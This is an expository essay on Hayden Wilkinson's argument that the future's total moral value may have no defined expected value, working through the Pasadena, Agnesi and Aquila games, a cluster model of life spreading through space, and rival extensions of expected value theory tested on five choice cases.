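# "The unexpected value of the future": Hayden Wilkinson on undefined expectations

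## Three moral claims and the games that have no expected value

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Many philosophers compare actions morally in the same way, weighting the value of each possible result by its probability. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Hayden Wilkinson argues that this method may fail for every choice anyone ever makes. The total value of the future may have no expected value, rather than a huge or infinite one, even if every possible future has a finite value.

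The argument first appeared in September 2022 in Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future*, Working Paper 17-2022 of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Wilkinson presented it as a problem for longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future. On 2 March 2026, the philosophy journal *Ergo* published a much revised version, which bases the problem on three general moral claims and moves the discussion of longtermism to a footnote.

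### The three claims and the case for longtermism

Impartiality is the claim that the moral value of a life does not depend in itself on when or where someone lives it. A life a million years from now counts for as much as an otherwise identical life today. Additivity is the claim that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its total value, summed over individual lives, is at least as great. Expected value theory is the claim that the best prospect is the one with the highest expected value, where a prospect is an option described by the probabilities of its possible outcomes. The theory is risk-neutral, so an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth exactly as much as a certain 50.

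All three claims concern which options are better, not what anyone is obliged to do. As Wilkinson points out, someone can accept all three and still think that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Additivity also does not specify how to measure the value in each life, so it allows giving extra weight to gains for the worse off.

Together, the three claims support an argument for longtermism. Under Impartiality, distant lives count in full; under Additivity, their values are added together; and under expected value theory, a large enough total can make up for a tiny probability. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24, but they also run the argument with a far more cautious figure of 10^14. Even with 10^14 future lives, lowering the risk of near-term human extinction by a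 millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, would be worth a million lives in expectation. Saving a million lives with malaria nets would cost $4 billion, at the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill use.

Every step of that calculation needs a definite number to multiply. Greaves and MacAskill note that the largest scenario to which one gives any credence tends to drive the estimate. For example, a 0.01% credence in a fully settled Milky Way with 10^36 lives contributes 10^32 expected lives. The method doesn't guarantee that the total approaches a fixed number as one adds larger and less likely scenarios. If some of those scenarios are immensely bad and others immensely good, the negative and positive totals may each grow without limit, leaving their sum undefined.

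In that case the three claims do not support choosing any option over another. Expected value theory ranks options by comparing their expected values, and here the options have none. They are not equally good either, since equality also requires expected values. Even an option and an exact copy of it do not count as equally good. Wilkinson treats this as a *reductio ad absurdum*. If the three claims, without a stronger principle for risk, imply that no available option is ever better than any other, at least one of the claims has to change. Longtermism could still be defended on other grounds, as Wilkinson acknowledged in 2022, but this popular argument for it would fail.

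### The Pasadena game

Decision theorists already had an example of a prospect with finite outcomes and no expected value: the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player gains 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. Wilkinson states the payoffs in units of moral value instead of money.

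| First heads on toss | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The payoffs grow almost as fast as the probabilities shrink, so the products in the last column shrink slowly. Adding them from the top gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …, which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. However, this sum is not the game's expected value.

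The same products can be added in a different order, with two gains for each loss: 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6 + …. Every term still appears exactly once. The running total is 0.833 after three terms, 0.926 after six and 0.962 after nine, and it approaches about 1.04, which is one and a half times the original sum. If the original sum is S, then half of S is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …. When we add this to S, matching terms of the same size, the halves cancel, the two quarters combine into −1/2, the sixths cancel, the two eighths combine into −1/4, and so on. The result is the reordered series, so its total is S plus half of S.

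Adding the terms in a different order can give any total. The gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and the losses alone add up to minus infinity. To reach 100, we can add gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it drops below, then gains again, and so on. The total can always cross 100 again because the remaining gains and losses still have infinite sums, and the overshoot shrinks towards zero because the terms do. This result is called the Riemann rearrangement theorem.

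The standard definition of an expected value excludes such cases. As Sprenger and Heesen state it in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, a game has an expectation only if multiplying the size of each payoff, ignoring its sign, by its probability and adding the results gives a finite sum. When that sum is finite, the order in which the terms are added doesn't affect the expectation. For the Pasadena game, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite.

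One could reply that the coin tosses already come in an order. *Putting Expectations in Order*, a 2007 response to Nover and Hájek, defends the view that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order. Sprenger and Heesen agree with Nover and Hájek that no order is privileged, and they list the payoffs by size, from the greatest loss to the greatest gain. This seems right for a theory in which only the probability of each value matters, because a different mechanism could produce the same values with the same probabilities without any sequence of tosses.

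Comparing expected values can fail even when one game is plainly better. The Altadena game, which Sprenger and Heesen also discuss, has the same coin and probabilities as the Pasadena game, but every payoff is one dollar higher, so the player ends up a dollar better off however the coin lands. Comparing expected values can't show that the Altadena game is better, because neither game has one.

### The Agnesi game and the trouble with symmetry

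The Pasadena game is lopsided and a little contrived. The Agnesi game is smoother. Its outcome can be any real number v, with probability density

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

This is a Cauchy distribution, and its graph is a single hump centred on zero, known as the Witch of Agnesi. It has no expected value, even though every gain is exactly as likely as a loss of the same size.

For a continuous distribution, the expected value is the integral of v × p(v) over all values of v. In this game, the part of the integral from 0 to M equals ln(1 + M²)/(2π). This is about 2.2 when M is a thousand and about 4.4 when M is a million, and every further thousandfold increase in M adds another 2.2. Because it grows without limit, the positive values contribute plus infinity. By symmetry, the negative values contribute minus infinity. The sum of the two is undefined, so the game has no expected value.

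The intuition that they cancel comes from cutting the distribution off at equal distances, −M and M, and letting M grow, which keeps the total at zero. But if the cut on the good side is always twice as far out, at 2M, the total approaches (ln 2)/π, about 0.22, and if that cut is at M², the total grows without limit. All three methods eventually take in the whole distribution. For a bell curve centred on zero, the answer is zero however one makes the cuts, because each half contributes a finite amount. Symmetry puts the expected value at the centre only if one exists, and the Agnesi game has none because its tails are heavy, meaning that the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink too slowly for the sum to settle. Valuing the game at zero therefore requires a principle that favours cuts at equal distances, which some proposed extensions of expected value theory supply.

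### Infinite expectations and infinite outcomes

The older St Petersburg game resembles the Pasadena game but has only gains. The player receives $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite in whatever order one adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls it absurd to claim that a rational agent should pay millions to play, given that half the time the prize is only $2. However unwelcome the result, expected value ranks the game above any finite sum. It gives no verdict on the Pasadena game, because the possible gains and the possible losses each contribute an infinite total.

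In Pascal's Wager, the argument for betting on God because the reward would be infinite, a single outcome has infinite value, so any positive probability of it makes the expected value infinite. In the Pasadena and Agnesi games, by contrast, every outcome has finite value. Wilkinson assumes throughout that outcomes have only finite value, partly because some philosophers think infinite value is impossible, and partly because the problems it causes seem solvable in ways that don't help with the Pasadena game. Denying that heaven or an endless civilisation could have infinite value therefore doesn't solve the problem of undefined expectations.

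### How a small chance spreads the problem

Any prospect that includes a chance of playing the Pasadena game has no expected value, however small the chance and whatever the other outcomes. Suppose a prospect gives the game with probability p > 0 and something ordinary otherwise. The game's gains contribute p × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …), which is infinite because any positive number times infinity is infinity. Its losses contribute minus infinity in the same way. The ordinary outcomes may add to the total of gains or the total of losses, but they can't reduce either, because probabilities are never negative.

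Pascal's Wager raises a similar problem. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* recounts the objection that any strategy with some positive probability of leading you to wager for God, such as flipping a coin to decide, also has infinite expected value. In the Pasadena case, any option with some positive probability of leading you to play the game has no expected value at all.

A small p moves the difficulty further down the table but doesn't remove it. If p is one in a trillion, the gains don't contribute even 1 to the sum until the number of tosses is about 870 billion digits long. The result therefore depends heavily on outcomes far beyond any we have physical reason to expect.

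### Might someone play a Pasadena game?

Wilkinson's first argument about the real future needs only one more premise, that a stranger might someday offer to toss a coin until it lands heads and then bring about an event whose moral value depends on the number of tosses. A natural process might also generate value with the same probabilities. This may be physically unrealistic, but it involves no contradiction, and people know very little about the far future, so giving it probability zero looks overconfident. If the probability is above zero, the prospect for the future as a whole contains a Pasadena game, and its expected value is undefined. Other events will add to or subtract from the game's payoff, but the expected value would remain undefined unless they were very closely anti-correlated with the payoffs, and there is no reason to expect that.

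The argument relies on a disputed principle called Regularity, which says that only impossible propositions have probability zero. Wilkinson thinks the argument causes trouble whether the relevant probability is the one the agent's evidence supports or the agent's own degree of confidence, so long as agents form their beliefs rationally. Still, Wilkinson does not think the probability is clearly above zero, and gives two reasons for doubt.

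One proposal draws on Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence includes everything that the person knows. On this view, people assign probabilities only after taking what they know as given, so anything that conflicts with their knowledge gets probability zero. Perhaps people know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game. They might know a physical law that forbids it. Wilkinson spelled out this suggestion in 2022, on the grounds that a chance mechanism able to produce arbitrarily large amounts of moral value seems physically impossible. Or they might reason that there are infinitely many possible games and that people will only ever face finitely many, so this one will not be among them. Or the idea may be so implausible that they know it is false. Sebastian Liu has a related proposal that puts knowledge into the decision theory instead, so that agents evaluate their options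 only after taking what they know as given.

The appeal to physics looks like the most solid of these routes to knowledge. The counting argument proves too much, since it would apply equally to any particular game that someone does go on to play. All of the routes also face a difficulty, because the first argument would work as well with an Agnesi game or any relative of it as with the Pasadena game. We would therefore need to know enough to rule out the whole family.

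The other doubt concerns the step from outcomes to distributions. It may be overconfident to give probability zero to the future's having value v or more, however large v is, but it does not follow that one must give positive probability to every possible *distribution* over those values. A bell curve, for example, assigns some probability to values beyond any limit, yet it has an expected value because its tails thin out fast enough. A person could therefore take every finite level of value seriously without giving any credence to a process with Pasadena-like chances. Wilkinson adds that rationality may not require entertaining every distribution, given the dire consequences of doing so. This is less persuasive than the distinction between outcomes and distributions, since the inconvenience of a belief is not usually evidence against it.

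Wilkinson concludes that the mere possibility of a Pasadena game is too weak a reason to give up expected value theory. Wilkinson's second argument starts from a model of life spreading through space. A simplified version of that model, the Aquila game, also has no expected value, and it does not require anyone to offer a strange bet.

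## The model on which the future has no expected value

Wilkinson's second argument starts from a time t beyond which we have almost no evidence about particular events. We can extend physical trends past t, such as the expansion of space, but we can't predict anything more specific. Wilkinson suggests that t might be a thousand years away or a billion. However late t is, some form of morally valuable life might survive until then. Wilkinson thinks it would be "wildly overconfident" to give that probability zero, far more so than giving probability zero to a Pasadena game.

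Wilkinson proposes an openly speculative model for the period after t. Life exists in separate clusters, which might be planets or whole groups of galaxies. Each year, a cluster has a chance μ of dying out and a chance λ of founding a new cluster. Both chances are constant over time and the same for every cluster. Wilkinson assumes that λ is no smaller than μ, on the grounds that this seems at least possible.

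The clusters also have to be isolated from one another. A civilisation on a single planet with a constant yearly risk of extinction will eventually die out, however small the risk. But if clusters can't affect each other, all life ends only if a separate calamity strikes each of them, which is less likely the more clusters there are. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space keeps accelerating, which would isolate the clusters. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that groups of galaxies will lose all contact with each other in around 150 billion years, when the space between them will be expanding too fast for even light to cross.

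Wilkinson measures the size of the future in cluster-years, so ten clusters that each last a century make 1,000 cluster-years. Each cluster-year has the same average value, but we don't know whether that value is good or bad, because the future may be one of immense misery. Wilkinson at first gives each possibility a probability of one half. Whether the value is good or bad is the same across the whole future and does not depend on the future's size.

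### The Aquila game

The model's exact probability distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one, the Aquila game. Its outcome can be any real number v, with probability density

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. The constant b is new in the published version. Without it, as in 2022, the curve rises so steeply near zero that the area under it is infinite, and no probability distribution can have that shape.

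Like the Agnesi game, the Aquila game has a single hump centred on zero, but its tails are heavier. Far from zero, an outcome a hundred times as large has a density a thousand times lower, compared with ten thousand times lower in the Agnesi game. Gains up to a large value M contribute roughly 2a√M to the expected value, so extending M a hundredfold multiplies their contribution by ten. Losses contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. The gains therefore add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the game has no expected value.

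### Which rates cause the problem

Whether the cluster model has tails like these depends on how λ compares with μ. The number of clusters follows a birth-and-death process. Kendall, in *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (1948), derived the probability that such a population dies out and, for constant rates, the distribution of its cumulative size, here total cluster-years.

Suppose that μ is 0.01 a year, so that a cluster lasts a century on average, and that life starts with one cluster. *Stochastic Population Models* (Geritz, 2011) shows that the expected number of clusters after n years is e^((λ − μ)n). If λ is below μ, that number shrinks towards zero, and adding it up over all future years gives an expected total of 1/(μ − λ) cluster-years. The general formula in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of the Total Cost* (Pollett and Stefanov) gives the same result.

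| Founding rate λ | Chance that life eventually dies out | Expected total cluster-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.0099 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.011 | about 91% | infinite |

When λ equals μ, extinction is certain, so every possible future has a finite number of cluster-years, yet the expected number of clusters stays at one for ever. The probability that any cluster survives after n years is 1/(1 + μn). After 1,000 years, life survives in one future in 11, but those futures contain 11 clusters on average. After a million years, it survives in one future in 10,001, with an average of 10,001 clusters. Each year therefore adds one cluster-year to the expected total, which grows without limit.

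Pollett and Stefanov credit a 1970 paper by D. R. McNeil with a shortcut that explains the shape of the tails. The total number of cluster-years has the same distribution as the time it takes a gambler to go broke, for a gambler who starts with one coin, wins coins at rate λ and loses them at rate μ. When the rates are equal, the game is fair and the gambler is sure to go broke eventually, but the average time this takes is infinite because a few lucky runs last extremely long. For very long runs, the probability density falls as the length to the power −3/2, as in the Aquila game.

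A different difficulty arises when λ is greater than μ. At λ = 0.011, the probability that life never dies out is 1 − μ/λ, or about 9%, in which case the future contains infinitely many cluster-years. If each cluster-year can be good or bad, their total value may be plus or minus infinity. Wilkinson sets infinite values aside and refers to other work on them, including a 2025 paper he wrote with Christian Tarsney.

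In a footnote, Wilkinson gives the exact distribution, from McNeil's paper, and states that it has no defined expectation whenever μ ≤ λ. Pollett and Stefanov derive the same formula, apart from the halving for good and bad futures, but they state it only for λ below μ, where extinction is certain. If we apply it at λ = 0.011, the area under the curve is only μ/λ, about 0.91, and the missing 9% is the probability of an infinite total. The tails of the remaining curve begin to shrink exponentially at around 42,000 cluster-years, and the futures that end total 1,000 cluster-years on average. The expected value is therefore undefined only because of the infinite futures.

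By this calculation, the model with known, constant rates produces finite outcomes without an expected value only when λ exactly equals μ, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two independent rates. In 2022, Wilkinson derived the Aquila game's tails only for λ = μ, but added that the more complicated distribution for λ > μ also has an undefined expected value.

However, nobody knows the rates, and uncertainty about them can make the expected total infinite even without a coincidence. Suppose that μ is 0.01 and that λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.01. Every future is then sure to end. The cases where λ is below 0.009 contribute about 230 cluster-years to the expected total. The cases between 0.009 and 0.0099 contribute another 230, since they are a tenth as likely but average ten times as many cluster-years. Those between 0.0099 and 0.00999 contribute 230 more, and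 so on without end, so the expected total is infinite.

Physicists know this effect from avalanches. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, describes a sand pile in which each rolling grain dislodges some average number of others. If the average is exactly one, avalanche sizes have the same −3/2 tails as the Aquila game. If the average instead passes smoothly through one, as it does when sand slowly builds up and then collapses, the tails have a power of −2, like those of the Agnesi game. These tails are thinner than the Aquila game's but still too heavy for an expected value to exist.

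In the cluster model, a range of rates that extends above equality also brings back a chance of infinite value. Wilkinson can reply that the argument still works for someone who accepts that infinite outcomes are possible but compares options by their finite outcomes alone, because the finite outcomes then have no expected value. Ordinary ignorance about λ and μ is therefore a better foundation for the argument than the Aquila game, which corresponds to a single exact ratio.

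### Can growth continue?

An obvious objection is that the number of clusters can't keep growing forever. Wilkinson accepts that endless exponential growth may be impossible, but says we don't know that it is. Wilkinson also points out that in the Aquila game, the probability of infinitely many cluster-years is zero, so the argument doesn't need endless growth.

The second reply is correct when λ equals μ, but the argument requires that the total have no upper limit, even if every individual future is finite. Suppose the rates are equal and no future can exceed 10^24 cluster-years. The expected total is then about 10^13, and the future has an ordinary expected value whatever the odds of its being good or bad. Any known limit, however large, would have the same effect.

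Cosmic expansion seems to impose such a limit. Ord calculates that we could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe, and none that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Once every group of galaxies is isolated, no group's inhabitants can settle another, so λ falls to zero for clusters of this kind. If N clusters exist at that point and μ stays at 0.01, their expected remaining total is only 100N cluster-years. The trend that protects clusters from each other also stops them from multiplying, and Wilkinson's definition of t allows us to project it.

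*Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reviews results from DESI, a large galaxy survey, which suggest that the dark energy behind the universe's accelerating expansion may change over time. The statistical significance reaches 4.2σ in some analyses but depends heavily on which supernova data researchers include. If the acceleration eventually stopped, Ord's limits might not apply, but clusters would also no longer be certain to drift permanently out of contact.

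Even then, energy might run out. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy, whatever the shape or expansion history of the universe, and that its conscious lifetime is therefore finite. They make an exception for "exotic and uncertain strong gravitational effects". Wilkinson's other possible source of isolated clusters, new "baby universes" that people might create and settle, would need an exception of this kind. Wilkinson cites some theoretical support for the idea of baby universes but calls the science far from settled.

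This is the most serious objection, because present physics limits how far life can spread in the ordinary version of the model, in which it expands from galaxy to galaxy. Wilkinson's argument can withstand the objection only if present physics might be incomplete or something like baby universes might be feasible.

### One catastrophe for every cluster

The model also assumes that clusters die out independently, but some exotic physical event might destroy the conditions for life everywhere at once. If such an event has a fixed chance of happening every year, adding clusters can't make extinction arbitrarily unlikely. Wilkinson replies that such events may be physically impossible, and that we should give that possibility some probability above zero. The overall prospect then includes some chance that the original model is right, which is enough to make the prospect's expected value undefined.

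A known yearly risk of universal catastrophe would give the equal-rates case an expected value. With a risk of one in a million a year, the expected total is about a million cluster-years. But when clusters multiply faster than they die, such a risk makes matters worse for expected value theory. Take λ = 0.011 and μ = 0.01, so that the expected number of clusters grows by about 0.1% a year, and add a universal risk of 0.05% a year. Something will eventually destroy all life, so every future is finite. Yet the expected number of clusters, allowing for the chance that all have gone, still rises by about 0.05% a year, so the expected total is infinite.

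So the catastrophe objection partly helps Wilkinson. A shared risk removes the infinite futures that appear when λ exceeds μ. The future is then finite but has no expected value across a range of rates, rather than only at one exact point. This version still requires unlimited exponential growth, so it does not answer Krauss and Starkman.

### Good and bad futures

Wilkinson agrees that a good future and a bad one are unlikely to have exactly equal chances. Future people will probably try to make their descendants happy, and they will have better technology and more resources to do it. A pessimist might expect misery instead. Wilkinson therefore introduces the Skewed Aquila game, which has density a₁/(b + |v|^(3/2)) for positive values and a₂/(b + |v|^(3/2)) for negative ones. The ratio a₁/a₂ gives the odds of a good future over a bad one.

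Skewing the game towards good futures doesn't give it an expected value. Even if good futures are 99 times as likely as bad ones, the bad ones contribute minus infinity, since 1% of an infinite total is infinite. The negative part would vanish only if the chance of a bad future were zero, and the game would then have an infinite expected value, like the St Petersburg game.

The assumption that size and quality are independent matters more here than the fifty-fifty split. Suppose larger futures are less likely to be bad, perhaps because miserable civilisations tend to stop expanding. If a future's chance of being bad is inversely proportional to its size, the losses add up to a finite amount while the gains remain infinite. Expected value theory would then rank the future above any finite value, though it still couldn't compare two such futures.

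Something similar happens if each cluster is more likely to be good than bad, independently of the others. In a very large future, the good clusters would almost certainly outweigh the bad ones, so enormous losses would be too unlikely to matter. The expected value is undefined rather than infinite only if we are unsure whether enormous futures would be good *as a whole*. That uncertainty seems reasonable, since one set of values or institutions could spread to every cluster.

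### How much depends on a non-zero probability

Wilkinson makes the same argument in replying on growth and on shared catastrophes. We can't rule out the conditions the model needs, so they get some probability above zero, and its size makes no difference. In 2022 Wilkinson suggested giving the Aquila game "a fairly high probability", but the published version requires only that it be "minimally probable".

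This makes the argument hard to refute with evidence. Astronomers could find more and more evidence for a limit on growth without changing the conclusion, as long as some doubt remained. It also brings back the difficulties of the Pasadena argument. Someone who thinks probabilities should take our knowledge as given could say that we know of a limit on energy, and so give unlimited growth probability zero. Wilkinson denies that we know this. Given how often cosmologists have revised their picture of the universe, that seems right, at least for limits meant to hold over all future time.

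Wilkinson points out that taking arbitrarily large futures seriously doesn't commit anyone to heavy tails, and that applies here too. But the cluster model improves on the Pasadena game by giving a reason for the heavy tails, which follow from a simple process in which settlements fail or found new ones. To avoid them within the model, one would have to be certain either that there is a ceiling or that λ stays clearly below μ. Certainty about the rates is hard to defend for a period defined by our lack of evidence about it.

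However, the argument doesn't establish that the Aquila game is a good description of the future. It depends on a few remote possibilities, such as new universes or unknown physics, and on the rule that any positive probability of them counts. A reader who rejects that rule will see the model as a reason to change how we treat tiny probabilities.

### Five test cases

If the argument works, expected value theory can't compare any two options that people actually face. Wilkinson uses five simplified choices to test possible replacements. These choices leave out everything about the future except the Aquila game and the changes an agent can make to it.

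- In No Change, someone chooses between two breakfast cereals that lead to exactly the same Aquila game, and the options should come out equally good.
- In Improving the Present, saving a child's life adds a fixed value s to every outcome of the game, which should make that option better.
- In Improving the Future, a political campaign raises the odds that future lives are good, a₁/a₂, without affecting whether humanity survives, and this should also count as better.
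- In Reducing Extinction Risk, an intervention raises the probability of playing the game at all instead of getting value 0, which should be better if the game is skewed towards good futures, worse if it is skewed towards bad ones, and neutral if it is symmetric.
- In Multifarious Changes, which Wilkinson considers the most realistic case, an option has two or more of these effects at once, such as lobbying that improves future institutions but uses money that could have helped the poor, and a theory should be able to compare the options even where intuition gives no clear answer.

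## Extending expected value theory

Wilkinson prefers to keep every ranking that expected value theory provides and add a rule for the prospects it can't compare. The alternative, giving up risk neutrality, would also change how we rank ordinary gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and risk aversion as separate challenges to expected utility theory. An extension keeps them separate because it fills a gap in the theory without adding risk aversion.

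Wilkinson cites several arguments for risk neutrality in ethics, including a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a choice affects only one person, for whom an even chance of 0 or 100 units of wellbeing is exactly as good as a certain 50. A moral theory that is averse to risk in total wellbeing ranks the certain 50 higher, although it is better for nobody. Harsanyi assumed that betterness for each person and betterness overall both obey the axioms of expected utility, and that options equally good for everyone are equally good overall. It follows that overall betterness depends on a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no extra caution about the total.

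### Matching outcomes by rank

Mark Colyvan proposed Relative Expectation Theory in 2008, and Wilkinson uses a later, stronger version. Instead of valuing each option separately, it compares the worst outcomes of one option with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and the best with the best. The quantile function v_A(P) gives the value lying a fraction P of the way along option A's distribution, so v_A(0.9) is the value that A has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Option A is at least as good as option B if

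RE(A, B) = ∫₀¹ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP ≥ 0.

When both options have expected values, this integral equals the difference between those values. It can also exist when neither option has an expected value. In Improving the Present, saving a life adds s at every quantile, so the integral is s. In No Change, it is zero. In Improving the Future, the campaign raises the value at every quantile, so it ranks as better.

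The method fails when an option changes the chance of survival. If the probability of playing the Aquila game rises from 50% to 60%, the best 1% of outcomes become better and the worst 1% become worse. The differences add up to infinity at one end and minus infinity at the other, so the integral is undefined. The theory therefore can't rank the options in Reducing Extinction Risk or Multifarious Changes. Earlier authors accepted this kind of gap because the Pasadena game and its relatives are peculiar prospects. Wilkinson replies that a decision theory is inadequate if it can't rank the options in choices that people actually face.

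### Averaging repeated plays

Kenny Easwaran's Weak Expectation Theory, also from 2008, values a game by what would happen if someone played it many times. A game has a weak expectation w if the average payoff over n independent plays becomes ever more certain to lie close to w as n grows. For the Pasadena game, w is ln 2 (Goodsell 2025, *Symmetries of Value*), the same total we get by adding the terms in the order of the coin tosses.

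Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the average over many plays can be a very poor guide to a single play. This objection seems especially relevant here because the future of the universe happens only once.

The Aquila game has no weak expectation. In the Agnesi game, the average of any number of plays has the same distribution as a single play, but in the Aquila game the average becomes more spread out as the number of plays grows. The chance of an outcome larger than v shrinks only as 1/√v, so the largest of n outcomes is typically proportional to n², and dividing by n leaves an average proportional to n. The average of 1,000 plays is about 1,000 times as spread out as one play. Weak Expectation Theory therefore settles none of the five cases, and can't even rank two identical Aquila games as equally good.

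### Cutting off the extremes

In 2014 Easwaran proposed a stronger rule, Principal Value Theory. It replaces every outcome above n or below −n with 0, calculates the expected value of what is left, and lets n grow. If the result approaches a finite limit, that limit is the option's principal value. For the symmetric Aquila game, the gains and losses cancel at every n, so the principal value is 0.

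The scale's zero point is conventional, but for some prospects, measuring value from a different zero moves the cuts in a way that changes the ranking. Easwaran therefore applies the rule only to "stable" prospects, for which this can't happen.

Wilkinson wrote in 2022 that the Aquila game is unstable and that Principal Value Theory can't evaluate it. He reverses this in a footnote to the published paper, where he describes the options in all five cases as stable. The 2022 condition supports the later view. Under that condition, each cut-off is multiplied by the probability of an outcome beyond it, and the difference between the products at n − k and n + k must shrink to zero as n grows. For the Aquila game, the product grows in proportion to √n, so the difference does shrink to zero. With k = 100, the gap between √(n + k) and √(n − k) is about 1 when n is 10,000 and 0.01 when n is 100 million.

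However, stability isn't enough for the Skewed Aquila game. Its gains and losses don't cancel, so the truncated total grows with √n and has no finite limit. By this calculation, the theory can't compare two games that are both skewed towards good futures, since both totals are infinite. The footnote is inconsistent about how many of the cases the theory handles, first giving three and then all five.

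Christopher Meacham's extension avoids this by combining the rule with Relative Expectation Theory. The extension matches the outcomes of two options by rank, takes the differences, and cuts off any larger than n. Wilkinson denied in 2022 that this settles all five cases, but accepts in 2026 that it does.

### Invariant Value Theory*

Wilkinson's own rule also matches outcomes by rank, but it cuts off equal amounts of probability instead of equal amounts of value. It ignores a small probability ε at each end of both distributions, adds up the remaining differences, and lets ε shrink to zero. Option A is at least as good as option B if

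IV*(A, B) = lim(ε→0⁺) ∫ from ε to 1−ε of (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP ≥ 0.

The asterisk distinguishes the rule from a simpler version that values each option separately. Both versions agree with expected value theory wherever it applies, and both value any symmetric prospect at its centre, because the two halves cancel for every ε.

In the first three cases, the starred rule gives the same answers as Relative Expectation Theory. It also gives the intuitive answer in Reducing Extinction Risk, whether or not the Aquila game is skewed, and it can rank the options in Multifarious Changes.

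| Theory | No Change | Improving the Present | Improving the Future | Reducing Extinction Risk | Multifarious Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Expectation | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weak Expectation | no | no | no | no | no |
| Principal Value | if symmetric | if symmetric | no | if symmetric | if symmetric |
| Principal Value with Meacham's extension | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
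| Invariant Value* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### A choice between survival and quality

The most difficult choices trade one effect on the future against another. Suppose that under option A humanity is certain to survive, and the future is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. Under option B humanity has a 0.5 chance of survival, but if it survives, the future is good with probability 0.75 and bad with probability 0.25. Extinction has value 0. For each option, multiplying the chance of survival by these probabilities gives the overall probability of a good future, g, and of a bad one, h.

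| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| g² − h² | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| g − h | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With Aquila tails, we can choose units so that the chance of a gain above some large v is g/√v and the chance of a loss beyond −v is h/√v. Gains up to a cut-off M contribute about g√M to the total. Under Invariant Value Theory*, the cut-off is the point where the chance of a larger gain is ε, so √M = g/ε and the gains contribute about g²/ε. Losses are cut off in the same way and subtract about h²/ε.

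If ε is one in a thousand, the rule counts option A's gains up to 360,000 and its losses down to −160,000, netting about 200. It counts option B's gains only up to about 141,000 and its losses down to about −16,000, netting about 125. A's lead of about 75 grows without limit as ε shrinks. Meacham's extension also favours A.

Now suppose we cut both options at the same absolute value. With M at a million, A's total is about 600 − 400 = 200 and B's is about 375 − 125 = 250. B is ahead, and its lead also grows without limit. This rule ranks options by g − h instead of g² − h². Goodsell describes a general version, which compares the truncated expected values of two prospects as the shared cut-off grows.

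### Is the choice of cut arbitrary?

Wilkinson considers the objection that Invariant Value Theory* adds up values in an arbitrary order. The theory starts at the median and moves outwards at equal speed towards both ends, but one could instead start a third of the way along the distribution and move twice as fast towards the top. Wilkinson replies that only the chosen order always assigns the value v to a prospect symmetric about v. He thinks anyone attracted to expected value theory should be indifferent between such a prospect and getting v for certain.

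This is a good reason to reject lopsided orders, but it doesn't help us choose between A and B. Cutting at the same absolute value also gives the symmetric Aquila game a value of 0, and the same game with s added to every outcome a value of s. The uniqueness Wilkinson claims holds among orders that move along the quantiles, and the rival rule doesn't place its cuts by quantile.

In 2022 Wilkinson gave another reason for cutting by probability: it doesn't depend on where the scale's zero lies. This is an advantage for unstable prospects. But with Aquila tails, moving the zero makes no difference to the other rule in the limit, so this reason doesn't favour A either.

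The conflict disappears if the tails are like those of the Agnesi game, where the probability of exceeding v falls as 1/v. Gains up to M then contribute g times the logarithm of M. A cut at g/ε gives g × ln(1/ε) plus a constant, so both rules rank options by g − h and rank B first. They could still give different rankings when g − h is the same for both options, because the rankings would then depend on the constants. Uncertainty about how fast clusters of life multiply and die out can produce Agnesi-like tails. But heavier tails always dominate in the limit, so any positive probability of an Aquila game would bring the conflict back if the options affect it.

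### The failure of Independence

Independence is the principle that mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the choice between A and B will matter, and an 80% chance that one will face the symmetric Aquila game whatever one chooses. Intuitively, the 80% chance of the Aquila game should not affect which of A and B is better.

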